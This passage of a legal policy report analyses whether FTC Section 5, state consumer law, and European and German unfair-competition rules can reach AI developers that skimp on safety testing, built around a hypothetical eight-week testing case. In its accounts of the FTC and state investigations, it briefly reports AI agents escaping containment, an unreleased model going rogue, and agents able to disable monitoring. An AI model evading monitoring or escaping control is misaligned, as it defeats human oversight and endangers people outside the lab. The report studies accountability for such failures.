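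The most influential decision came in 1984, in a case lawyers call Ethyl. Ethyl was one of a few companies that made lead additives for petrol. The companies announced price rises well in advance, quoted prices that included delivery, and in some contracts promised that no other customer would pay less. The FTC believed these practices helped them keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The appeals court found that each company had acted independently and for ordinary business reasons.

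Under the Ethyl test, when companies in a concentrated industry have made no agreement, even a tacit one, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct before it can call a practice unfair. Such a sign could be evidence that the company meant to harm competition, or the absence of an independent, legitimate business reason for its conduct. The court gave these two as examples, so other signs of oppression might also be enough.

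The U.S. Chamber of Commerce draws three complaints from the appeals court decisions: the FTC had offered no clear way to tell proper conduct from improper, businesses could not tell how to comply, and the agency's discretion needed some limit. A case about AI testing would face all three complaints unless the FTC could explain how much testing is enough.

### From one page to sixteen

The FTC issued its first general guidance on the ban in 2015, in a one-page statement. The agency promised to follow the policy behind the antitrust laws, which it described as promoting consumer welfare. It said it would look for actual or likely harm to competition, taking account of efficiencies and business reasons, much as courts do under the rule of reason. It also said it would be less likely to use Section 5 alone where the older antitrust statutes were sufficient.

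Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented. She supported the principles but complained that the statement gave no examples of lawful and unlawful conduct. The FTC brought no case that relied on the statement, so her objection was never tested.

A new majority withdrew the policy in July 2021. They thought it was shortsighted and believed that Congress had told the agency to go further than the older statutes (FTC, 2021). According to JD Supra, the FTC also claimed that reliance on the rule of reason "hamstrings its enforcement mission". In November 2022, the commissioners voted three to one for a sixteen-page replacement (Morgan Lewis, *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5*, 2022).

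Under the 2022 statement, conduct must first qualify as a method of competition. The company must have done something in the market, so high barriers to entry that it did not create, for example, would not count. The conduct must also relate to competition, though the connection can be indirect.

The next step is to decide whether the method is unfair, based on two considerations. The first is the character of the conduct, for which the FTC lists several kinds: coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive or predatory conduct, similar uses of economic power, and conduct that otherwise restricts or excludes others. The second is whether the conduct tends to harm competitive conditions, for instance by affecting consumers, workers or other businesses.

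The FTC weighs these considerations on a sliding scale: the more plainly unfair the conduct is, the less evidence the FTC needs that it tends to harm competition. The FTC does not have to show that harm has already occurred, define a market or prove that the company has market power. It can also consider the effects of similar conduct by other companies. One developer's shortened tests might make little difference to the market, but the FTC could consider what happens when several developers shorten theirs.

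The company can then offer a justification, which it must prove. The reason must be genuine, the benefits must reach others in the same market, and any restriction must go no further than necessary. The FTC does not weigh the benefits against the harms numerically. The more obviously unfair the conduct, the less likely any justification is to succeed.

As of September 2026, the FTC's Republican chair, Andrew Ferguson, had neither endorsed nor rejected the statement, which "remains formally on the books", according to Mondaq's *Old Debates Die Hard*. His practice points towards the older approach. In cases on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor, he applies what he describes as the rule of reason, asking whether the harm to competition outweighs benefits that the company could not have achieved in a less restrictive way.

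### Breaking a general law to save money

In its 2022 statement, the FTC limited the ban in a way that bears directly on safety. It wrote that violations of generally applicable laws, such as environmental or tax laws, would be "unlikely to constitute a method of competition" when they "merely give an actor a cost advantage". A chemical company that illegally dumps waste and uses the savings to undercut its rivals would therefore normally fall outside the ban.

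Without such a limit, almost any offence that saves money could become an FTC case, and the agency would be enforcing tax law, building codes and much else that Congress gave to other bodies. A developer that cuts its testing can argue that its position is stronger than the chemical company's, because if saving money by breaking the law is not a method of competition, neither is saving money by skipping tests that no law requires.

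That argument works best when the conduct's only effect is to lower costs. Dumping waste doesn't change the paint or solvent that customers receive. Skipping tests for dangerous capabilities, like skipping a brake inspection on a car, can change what customers receive, because the developer would have fixed or withheld the model if the tests had found a fault.

The developer in the eight-week case also saved time, which won it the sale. Launching an unfinished product to reach a buyer first is a more direct way of competing than lowering a general expense. A lawyer for the developer would answer that saving time is no different from saving money, since any saving can help a company win customers, as the chemical company's lower price does. But the FTC needs only an indirect connection with competition.

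If a statute does require the tests, the exclusion still may not apply, because a law written for a handful of frontier developers is hard to call "generally applicable". The exclusion also covers only violations taken "by themselves", so it would not protect a developer that broke a safety law and then told customers it had obeyed. And the word "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions. The passage is therefore a serious obstacle to a claim based only on money saved, but a smaller one if the FTC can show that the missing tests changed the product and decided the sale.

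### The dispute over the 2022 statement

Christine Wilson, the commissioner who voted against the 2022 statement, thought it left companies almost no defence. Morgan Lewis quotes her as saying that once the FTC labelled conduct unfair on its face, the company would be told to "Go directly to jail". She objected that the FTC could act against a company based on a mere tendency to cause harm, even if that tendency resulted partly from the conduct of others.

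The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly considers words such as "exploitative" and "abusive" too subjective to guide a business. It also points out that all but one of the Supreme Court cases cited for the statement's central claim are at least fifty years old. It argues that vague rules make companies avoid useful conduct that carries any risk of a lawsuit. It wants the FTC instead to announce which particular practices it will challenge, and why.

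The majority replied that the agency must do what Congress asked of it. Khan said in the FTC announcement that enforcers must use discretion, "but that doesn't give us the right to ignore a central part of ...". Insurance Journal (2022) also reported her view that, in the digital economy, the reward for capturing a market quickly can lead businesses to "play fast and loose with the rules".

The majority's broad reading of the statute has good support. Congress deliberately chose a broad phrase, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1934 and 1972 that the ban extends beyond antitrust law. But this does not answer the complaint that the standard is unclear. A developer cannot tell from the 2022 statement whether one, four or eight weeks of testing would be lawful. Appeals courts rejected earlier cases partly because of this kind of uncertainty.

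Support for a broader Section 5 now comes from both parties. In September 2026 Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, called for more cases that do not depend on the older antitrust statutes, including some about new market practices that affect young competitors. Mondaq notes that he too did not make clear what conduct would violate Section 5.

### Who decides what is unfair

Two legal developments limit what the FTC could achieve by writing its own definition of corner-cutting. One is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright. Courts had previously accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The FTC had claimed in 2022 that Congress meant courts to defer to it as "an independent, expert agency".

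Loper Bright changes less for this ban than it may seem to, because the Supreme Court had reserved the final word for judges as early as 1931. In Keppel, however, the Court gave weight to the FTC's opinion, because the FTC had made clear findings supported by evidence and Congress had arranged the commissioners' terms so that they could build up expertise.

Both reasons have since weakened. In Trump v. Slaughter the Supreme Court allowed the President to dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, so the agency can no longer call itself independent. Ferguson said in September 2026 that the FTC was "well and fully done" with bringing conduct cases before its own tribunal. If it sues in federal court instead, the judge will find the facts, so courts will have no FTC findings to respect.

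The FTC itself has begun to read its powers more narrowly. National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories* describes a 2026 policy that cites Loper Bright in rejecting a theory of discrimination in lending. The FTC also gave up its claim that the consumer limb of Section 5 covers discrimination that no specific statute forbids. It may be similarly slow to use Section 5's general language on unfairness as a substitute for an AI safety statute.

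The other development is that the FTC's rule on non-compete clauses failed. The agency proposed in January 2023 to declare nearly all such clauses an unfair method of competition. Employers sued after the FTC adopted the rule, and courts blocked it or struck it down, mainly because they found the agency had no power to make rules of this kind. The agency's new leaders dropped the appeals in 2025.

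The appeals courts did not rule on the question because the FTC dropped its appeals. In 1973, an appeals court had upheld the FTC's power to make rules, a decision the Chamber calls questionable. But the FTC has just accepted defeat and is unlikely to issue a rule requiring every frontier developer to finish certain tests before release. If it tried, developers could expect a court to suspend the rule while they challenged it.

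The FTC can still bring individual cases, and it has continued to do so without relying on the older antitrust statutes. Mondaq's *The Curtain Rises Again On FTC Act Section 5* describes a case against Gateway Services, a pet cremation business that used non-compete clauses, and another against Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. The FTC did not allege collusion or monopoly in either case. Both companies settled, so no appeals court has examined the FTC's reasoning.

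### The eight-week case under Section 5

The FTC could make a respectable argument against the developer that stopped testing after one week. The developer won the insurer's business by launching early, which makes the early launch a method of competition. Its rival is the injured competitor that was missing in the 1931 case. The rival also faced the choice that troubled the Court in Keppel, which was to lose the customer or join in conduct it thought wrong by dropping tests it believed necessary.

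Losing one contract does not harm competition as a whole, but the 2022 statement requires only that the conduct tend to cause such harm. If developers that test fully keep losing contracts to those that do not, testing will shrink across the industry and customers will have fewer careful suppliers to choose from. The FTC would present this as a loss of quality, which antitrust law recognises as a harm alongside higher prices.

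The developer would answer that the insurer got a model it wanted, and got it sooner, while the rival is still in business and can bid for the next contract. The developer chose the eight weeks itself, and another company might have chosen two without anyone calling it unfair. The court in Keppel could point to a long-standing public policy against lotteries, but here the FTC would be asking judges to invent the standard and apply it to past conduct.

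Under the Ethyl test, the case depends heavily on why the developer launched early. Wanting to win a customer is not an intention to harm competition. If the company automated its tests and covered everything in a week, it also has a legitimate reason and should win easily. If it skipped the outside review and most of the tests for dangerous capabilities, the FTC can argue that passing risk to policyholders and strangers is not a legitimate way to save seven weeks. A court might accept that argument, but the developer will reply that bringing a product to market quickly is among the most ordinary business reasons.

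The answer would also depend on what the insurer knew. Suppose the developer disclosed that it had tested the model for one week, and the insurer preferred to have it at once. The insurer made an informed choice, and any remaining danger falls mainly on people outside the market. That danger may be a good reason for safety regulation, but it is a weak basis for a competition case.

Now suppose the developer let the insurer believe that it had followed its published eight-week plan. That is deception, which is on the FTC's list, and it makes the case more like the one over misleading safety claims about Marmola. The rival lost a customer that might have paid for careful testing if it had known the truth. The FTC would no longer have to persuade a court that eight weeks is the right length, only that the developer gave a false impression that was likely to divert trade.

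If a company deceived no one, the FTC would probably lose in an appeals court today. The 2022 statement gives the FTC an arguable case but does not bind judges, and the decisions of the 1980s favour a company that had no clear standard to follow. The FTC's chances are much better if there was deception, but it would then have little reason to rely on this ban, because the consumer protection part of Section 5 covers the same misleading claim and does not require an injured competitor.

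## Rules against unfair and deceptive treatment of customers

The consumer protection part of Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and unfairness and deception have separate legal standards. A company that tells the truth about a practice can still be acting unfairly, and a claim can be deceptive even if the product works well. The difference matters for AI testing because one developer may break a promise about its tests, while another may have made no promises and test very little.

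### The unfairness test

In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising to children, partly because it considered such advertising unfair. Congress reacted angrily, and in 1980 the agency published a narrower account of what it would call unfair. Congress wrote most of that account into the FTC Act in 1994, in a passage that lawyers cite as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC can now call a practice unfair only if:

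1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or damage to health. According to the 1980 statement, a small loss to each of many people can qualify, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as its main reason for finding it unfair. The tradition against lotteries that helped the agency in the candy case would therefore count for less under this test.

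The injured people don't have to be the company's own customers. Neovi ran Qchex, a website for creating and sending cheques. It did too little to check that users owned the accounts they drew on, and fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. In 2010 an appeals court agreed with the FTC that Neovi's conduct was unfair, even though other people had committed the fraud. A developer whose model helps criminals steal from strangers could face the same argument.

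The FTC has already applied the test to a company's alleged failure to check an AI system. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. According to a post by FTC staff, the agency alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it or to monitor it afterwards. Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often the system matched the wrong person. The allegation did not depend on Rite Aid having promised shoppers that it would run such tests.

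The Rite Aid case is of limited value for frontier AI because the company settled, so no appeals court reviewed the FTC's reasoning, and because the system had already harmed people. The staff post also describes speculation about human extinction as "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". Testing for catastrophic capabilities is further from the agency's ordinary work than testing the accuracy of facial recognition.

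### The deception test

The FTC set out its deception test in 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of claims about safety. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt.

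A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot as safe for medical questions but has never tested its medical answers. The advertisement is deceptive even if the chatbot later turns out to be excellent. This rule applies even to some developers that never mention testing, because a confident safety claim implies that the company has evidence for it.

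The FTC has used the deception test for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. The settlement included an order about future conduct, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over FTC allegations that it had violated the order.

A safety framework resembles a privacy policy in that a company writes its own and outsiders rely on it. If a framework promises an outside review before every release, the FTC can compare the promise with the company's records without deciding how much testing a model needs. In an unfairness case without such a promise, the agency would have to show which tests were missing, what harm was likely as a result, and why that harm outweighed the value of an earlier launch.

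Rules against deception can also be hard to apply to safety promises. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project showed that a company may read its own framework more narrowly than outsiders do. A company can also rewrite a promise before breaking it. FTC staff have warned companies against quietly changing their terms of service. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that quietly revises its safety framework shortly before a launch, because customers who relied on the old wording would still be misled.

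### Precedents from data security

The FTC has spent about two decades deciding when poor data security is unfair. Security is like safety testing in that it costs money, customers cannot see how well the company does it, and criminals cause much of the harm when it is poor. Section 5 does not specify how much security is enough.

Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They took the details of more than 619,000 customers, and fraudulent charges came to at least $10.6 million. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham answered that it was a victim of crime, and that the FTC had never told companies what level of security the law required.

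The appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. A company can be responsible for a foreseeable crime that its carelessness makes possible. The three-part test also gave Wyndham enough warning, because it requires a company to compare the probability and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of better security. The court noted that Wyndham had been hacked more than once and should have realised by the second attack that its security might fail that comparison. The court decided only that the case could continue, and Wyndham settled a few months later, before any trial on its security.

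The court also pointed out that Wyndham's privacy policy had overstated the company's security. Customers who believed the policy had no reason to choose another hotel, and so could not reasonably avoid the harm. A false promise about AI testing could help prove unfairness for the same reason.

Nothing has gone wrong yet in the eight-week case, which makes it more like the FTC's 2017 case against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras. The FTC alleged serious security flaws but did not identify any customer whose data had been stolen. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because it alleged only possible injury. He allowed several deception claims to go ahead because D-Link had advertised its products as secure. The FTC could have rewritten the unfairness claim around the money customers had spent on insecure devices, but it pursued only the deception claims.

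The third precedent, LabMD, concerns what the FTC can order a company to do. LabMD tested tissue samples for cancer. An employee installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the company's carelessness was unfair, but objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice. If the FTC later accused the company of disobeying, a judge would have to choose between experts with different ideas of reasonable security, and might punish LabMD for failing to meet an unwritten standard. The court also wanted the FTC to base its idea of unfairness on well-established law, such as the law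 of negligence.

The FTC has since written more detailed orders. An order to "test frontier models reasonably" would be too vague, as the order against LabMD was. The agency could instead forbid a developer to release a model until it has completed specific tests for dangerous capabilities, obtained an outside review and recorded why it judged the results acceptable. These requirements may soon be out of date. The FTC could take them from the developer's own framework, because a company would struggle to argue that it can't understand commitments it published itself.

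### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the leading American AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluation group, and began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says it began in the summer.

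On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Her source said the focus was on possible consumer protection violations, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. The source also said that demands to outside AI organisations would follow. The inquiry therefore falls under the ban on unfair or deceptive practices and, as far as is known, not under the ban on unfair methods of competition.

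The listed documents would be relevant to both parts of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Marketing materials show what the companies told customers, which is relevant to deception. Records of incidents and safeguards would help the FTC decide whether the companies' precautions were adequate, as it did in its data security cases. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* makes the same connection and describes the inquiry as examining whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users.

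The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI said safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the agency. In its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

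Ferguson, the FTC's chair, hinted at how he might argue a case when he told Reuters in September that records of the incidents showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, developers will find it harder to call the damage unforeseeable. But the incidents he described happened mainly during testing, and the victims were outside organisations. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, or find a misleading statement that customers relied on.

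### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Florida had sued in June, and California and Oregon followed on 16 and 17 November, bringing the total to eleven states. In December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observed that the eight attorneys general who sued in October had not waited for federal AI rules.

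In the October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe, especially for children. Bernard and Hendrix list several statements that the states consider misleading, including a pledge to spend a larger share of the company's computing power on safety research, which the states say it did not keep. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

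In its complaint, Idaho comes closest to explaining how deception wins business. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the state's argument that false assurances of safety made people trust ChatGPT more, which attracted users, raised revenue and "solidified its early market advantage". A competitor could make almost the same argument. But Idaho is suing on behalf of consumers, and it mentions the advantage to show what OpenAI gained by misleading the public.

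The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it was monitoring its experimental models and testing them in secure environments, when its safeguards were too weak to contain them. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The deception claim would be fairly simple if a court accepted those facts, whereas a claim based only on careless testing would need more argument about how secure a test environment has to be.

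Oregon is suing OpenAI for at least 2 billion dollars. *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) summarises the case as one about endangering children and lying to their parents. The suit includes two claims under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, along with negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance, according to *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Oregon also cites tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children. In more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the teenage version of OpenAI's chatbot offered no source of help a quarter of the time. Outside tests like these can show that a product is unsafe without access to the developer's records, but they reveal little about how the developer tested it.

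OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to protections for young people that it said many other AI products lack. It also told the states that policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Being more careful than competitors may help a company against a charge of unfairness, but it is a weak defense against a charge of deception, because even the most careful company in an industry can exaggerate how careful it is.

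Most of the states want penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas has also asked for limits on advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards, TheWrap reported. State courts do not have to follow the LabMD decision, but as in that case, a judge who grants such an order will have to say which safeguards are enough.

### Whether enforcement punishes disclosure

Much of the evidence in these cases came from OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, California also relies on reports in which OpenAI disclosed that internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The states would have had less to cite against a developer that had the same problems but published nothing, so companies may conclude that disclosing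 problems increases their legal risk.

Evaluators also face this risk. According to Infobae, both OpenAI and Anthropic used METR to analyse their safety incidents. If analysing an incident leads to a federal investigation, other groups may charge more for the work or decline it.

However, a deception case usually depends on what a company said before the truth came out. An honest report ends the deception and limits how many customers it affects. California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, and describes the company's answers to subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

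The concern is most serious for voluntary reports of near misses that outsiders would otherwise never have known about. American aviation partially solves this problem by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect the report while leaving the company answerable for false advertising. Compulsory reporting would also help, since companies could not legally stay silent. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has already told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

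### When a safety measure could count as deception

In mid-2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. It argued that a company may deceive customers if it distorts its system's answers to pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives", since customers expect accurate and objective answers, partly because of what companies tell them. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and comments closed on 31 July.

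The proposal followed an executive order from President Trump about state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with discrimination by AI systems, as an example of a law that seems to require this. It claimed that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict.

Safety training also changes a model's answers. Suppose a developer advertises its model as an accurate scientific assistant but trains it to leave out key steps when someone asks how to grow a dangerous virus. A legitimate researcher might believe the incomplete answer is complete. This has the elements of deception, because the developer has made a claim about accuracy, departed from it without telling the user, and affected a decision the user cares about.

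An open refusal is different because the user knows that the model will not answer and so is not misled. Most safety measures could therefore be allowed under the proposal if developers disclosed them. But fully disclosing how a filter works would help people get past it, so a developer would probably describe the kinds of requests it restricts and keep the exact rules secret.

The FTC's announcement does not define an ideological objective, so what counts as one could change with the commissioners. Preventing someone from making a weapon is not an ideological objective in any ordinary sense, but the agency is more likely to see one in measures against biased or hateful answers, which many developers also count as safety work. A developer might avoid useful safeguards because it could not predict how the agency would describe them.

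There are also legal objections. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply the law but lacks the force of a statute, so a court may not accept that it can override Colorado's legislature. Developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about what a model will say. And the states are taking the opposite approach. Oregon blames OpenAI because ChatGPT often failed to offer help to young people in crisis, a fault the company can correct only by changing the model's answers.

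### Professional diligence in Europe and Britain

The general test in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to significantly distort the average consumer's buying decisions. Professional diligence means the special skill and care that a trader can reasonably be expected to show consumers, in line with honest market practice or good faith in its field.

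The word "honest" helps keep the standard from falling when every developer cuts its testing. Official British guidance from 2008, on a test copied from the Directive, explained that poor practice cannot become acceptable merely because it is widespread. A court could therefore ask what careful developers would do, even if few currently do it. The court would still need evidence of what careful developers would do, and experts disagree about how long and how thoroughly to test a frontier model.

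A claimant must also show that the practice was likely to change consumers' buying decisions, perhaps because they would have refused the model had they known its developer had skipped tests. The Directive protects consumers' economic interests and leaves product safety to other laws, so it is better suited to a person who paid for a badly tested model than to someone the model helped to injure.

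Misleading claims are easier to challenge here too. An Austrian travel agency advertised that it had exclusive rights to rooms in certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this but then gave rooms to a competitor, which sued the agency. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court need not ask whether a trader was diligent if its claim meets the Directive's test for misleading practices, so the agency's care in obtaining the hotels' promises did not excuse the untrue advertisement.

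Britain moved its version of these rules into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and they have applied since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken them without first going to court. It can fine the company up to £300,000 or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the EU, when national authorities act together against a practice affecting several countries, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in those countries.

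Such fines are large enough to deter a developer in the two-developer example, where the fine had to exceed 250 million dollars if the chance of being caught was one in ten. Under the British limit, any company with annual turnover above 2.5 billion dollars could face a fine of that size.

### Applying the tests to the eight-week case

Suppose first that the developer never told the insurer it had departed from its published plan. The plan is a specific claim about safety, so the FTC would presume that it mattered to buyers. A buyer who had read it would reasonably assume that the developer had followed it. The FTC would not need to prove that an accident had happened or that the model is dangerous. The developer's best defence is to show that it corrected the impression before the insurer signed, for instance in a system card that clearly stated how long the tests had lasted.

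A developer that automated its tests and finished them all in a week has literally broken the same promise. It could argue that the difference was not material because the insurer cared about how thorough the tests were, not how long they took. That argument is strong if the records show that it ran every planned test. The developer could have avoided the dispute by explaining the change or promising particular tests instead of a number of weeks.

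The case is much harder if the developer never published a plan or claimed that its model was safe. The FTC would then need the unfairness test, and if no accident had happened yet, it would have to prove that substantial injury was likely. The judge in the D-Link case wanted more than a possibility of injury. The FTC could cite its 1980 view that a significant risk is enough, but the tests the developer skipped were the best way to measure that risk.

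A small change in this missing number can change the result, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose customers gain 7 million dollars from getting the model seven weeks earlier, and another 5 million because the developer passes on what it saved on testing. Suppose also that full testing would catch a fault that would otherwise cost policyholders 500 million. If the chance of such a fault is 2 percent, the average loss is 10 million, which is less than the 12 million benefit, so the early launch passes the third part of the test. At 3 percent, the average loss is 15 million and the launch fails. The break-even point is 2.4 percent, and nobody can currently estimate the chance of a hidden fault in a frontier model that precisely.

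The insurer could perhaps have avoided the injury by asking for test results, but its policyholders did not choose the model and may not know their insurer uses one. An unfairness case would therefore be stronger if the FTC brought it on the policyholders' behalf.

A European or British authority would have a somewhat better argument against the silent developer under the professional diligence requirement, provided that the developer also sold the model to individuals. The authority could compare one week of testing with what careful developers do, and it would not have to quantify the harm. It would have to prove that consumers would have chosen differently. That is plausible for a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, but less so for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

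Federal and state remedies differ more than the tests do. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5's general ban, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has found it harder to recover customers' money. State attorneys general can usually seek penalties for a first violation. California's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts each misled customer separately, but it would be small in a case about one insurer.

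### Business customers, bystanders and rivals

The insurer may not count as a consumer. The FTC has often protected small businesses under Section 5, but a large insurer with its own lawyers would be an unusual victim. State laws vary, and Texas excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more from its main consumer statute. The EU Directive and the British rules on professional diligence cover only dealings with individuals acting outside their trade. Other European and British rules protect businesses from misleading advertising. These would give the insurer some protection against a false claim about testing, but very little against inadequate testing without such a claim. It would mostly have to rely on its contract.

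A bystander injured by a cyberattack that a model made possible never read the developer's safety claims, and so was not deceived by them. The Qchex case suggests that American unfairness law can still protect bystanders, at least when they lose money. But they cannot bring an FTC case themselves, and European rules about buying decisions do not fit people who bought nothing.

The rival that tested for eight weeks and lost the contract cannot use Section 5 either. It can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, if it shows that the developer made false claims in its advertising and that those claims reduced the rival's sales or damaged its reputation. A published safety plan might count as advertising if the developer used it to attract customers, but a private remark to one insurer probably would not. The Act does not help the rival if the developer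 made no false claim, however little the developer tested. In much of Europe, a rival can sue over a competitor's misleading practices towards consumers, as the travel company did in Austria.

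## General fairness clauses in Europe and Asia

Under American law, a company that loses a contract to a less careful developer can do little if the developer made no false claims. Many other countries ban unfair competition more broadly, based on Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents, trademarks and related rights. The treaty requires member countries to provide "effective protection against unfair competition", which it defines as any act of competition "contrary to honest practices in industrial or commercial matters".

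The treaty follows its definition with three examples: causing confusion with a competitor, discrediting a competitor with false allegations, and misleading the public about the nature, manufacture or characteristics of goods. A false statement about testing resembles the third, although the treaty mentions only goods and developers mostly sell access to their models as a service. Testing too little and saying nothing about it fits none of the examples, so a claimant would have to rely on the general definition.

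### How judges decide what is honest

Courts and agencies use three kinds of evidence, often together, according to Senftleben's *Status Report on the Protection Against Unfair Competition in WIPO Member States* (2022).

Custom is the traditional evidence of what counts as an honest practice. In a 2018 dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, World Trade Organization panels described a dishonest practice as one contrary to what people in a market would "usually or customarily" regard as truthful and fair. That standard falls if developers all cut their testing together, and critics cited by Senftleben object that businesses can in effect write the standard by which courts will judge them. The standard also depends on which businesses the court counts, because a few leading laboratories may have different practices from the many smaller companies that release models.

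Judges can also ask whether the company obeyed the law. This test is simpler, but it does not help in the eight-week case because no statute sets a testing period.

Under the remaining approach, a judge asks what competition needs to work properly and weighs the interests of competitors, consumers and the public. The WTO panels also allowed for this approach. It suits AI testing better than relying on custom, because the judge need not accept a practice that developers adopted only because their rivals did. But it gives the judge little guidance on how to weigh the benefit of releasing a product earlier against a small chance of great harm.

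WIPO's *Model Provisions on Protection Against Unfair Competition* (1996), a non-binding guide for legislators, would help a claimant. It treats omissions as potentially unfair, such as giving too little information about a product's possible side effects. It also advises courts to take industry codes into account and, when the competitors come from different countries, to consider what counts as honest in international trade. A court could therefore look beyond the practices of its own country's developers.

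### Germany

Section 3(1) of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition reads, in the English translation published by WIPO, "Unfair commercial practices shall be illegal." Later sections describe particular unfair practices, such as deception and deliberately obstructing a competitor. Judges can apply section 3(1) to comparable conduct that those sections do not cover. Separate provisions deal with professional diligence towards consumers and with breaches of other statutes.

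Civil courts decide these cases, usually after a competitor or an association sues. Beater and Lüder (2023) explain in *Vorlesung Wettbewerbsrecht* that a harmed competitor can obtain compensation and an order to stop the conduct. A company can be liable even if it has no market power. Heidenreich notes in *The New German Act Against Unfair Competition* that cartels and mergers come under a different statute.

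The most relevant decision is a 2007 ruling on eBay by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). An association of video retailers had sued eBay because sellers were using the site to offer media that German law kept from minors. The court held that a business whose conduct creates a serious danger of others breaking the rules must take reasonable steps to limit that danger, and that failing to do so could itself be unfair competition. Once someone had reported an illegal offer, eBay had to block it and try to prevent similar ones.

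A frontier developer also creates a danger that other people will misuse what it provides, and testing is a reasonable way to limit that danger. However, eBay's duty arose after someone had reported a specific offer, whereas a developer tests to find dangers nobody has reported. The sellers were also breaking rules that protect people in the marketplace, which are different from the rules a criminal breaks by using a model to attack a power station. The BGH (2012) later refused to hold a company liable on this ground unless it met the ordinary conditions for committing the infringement, alone or with others. The eBay ruling is therefore useful to a claimant arguing for a duty to test, but that duty is far from settled.

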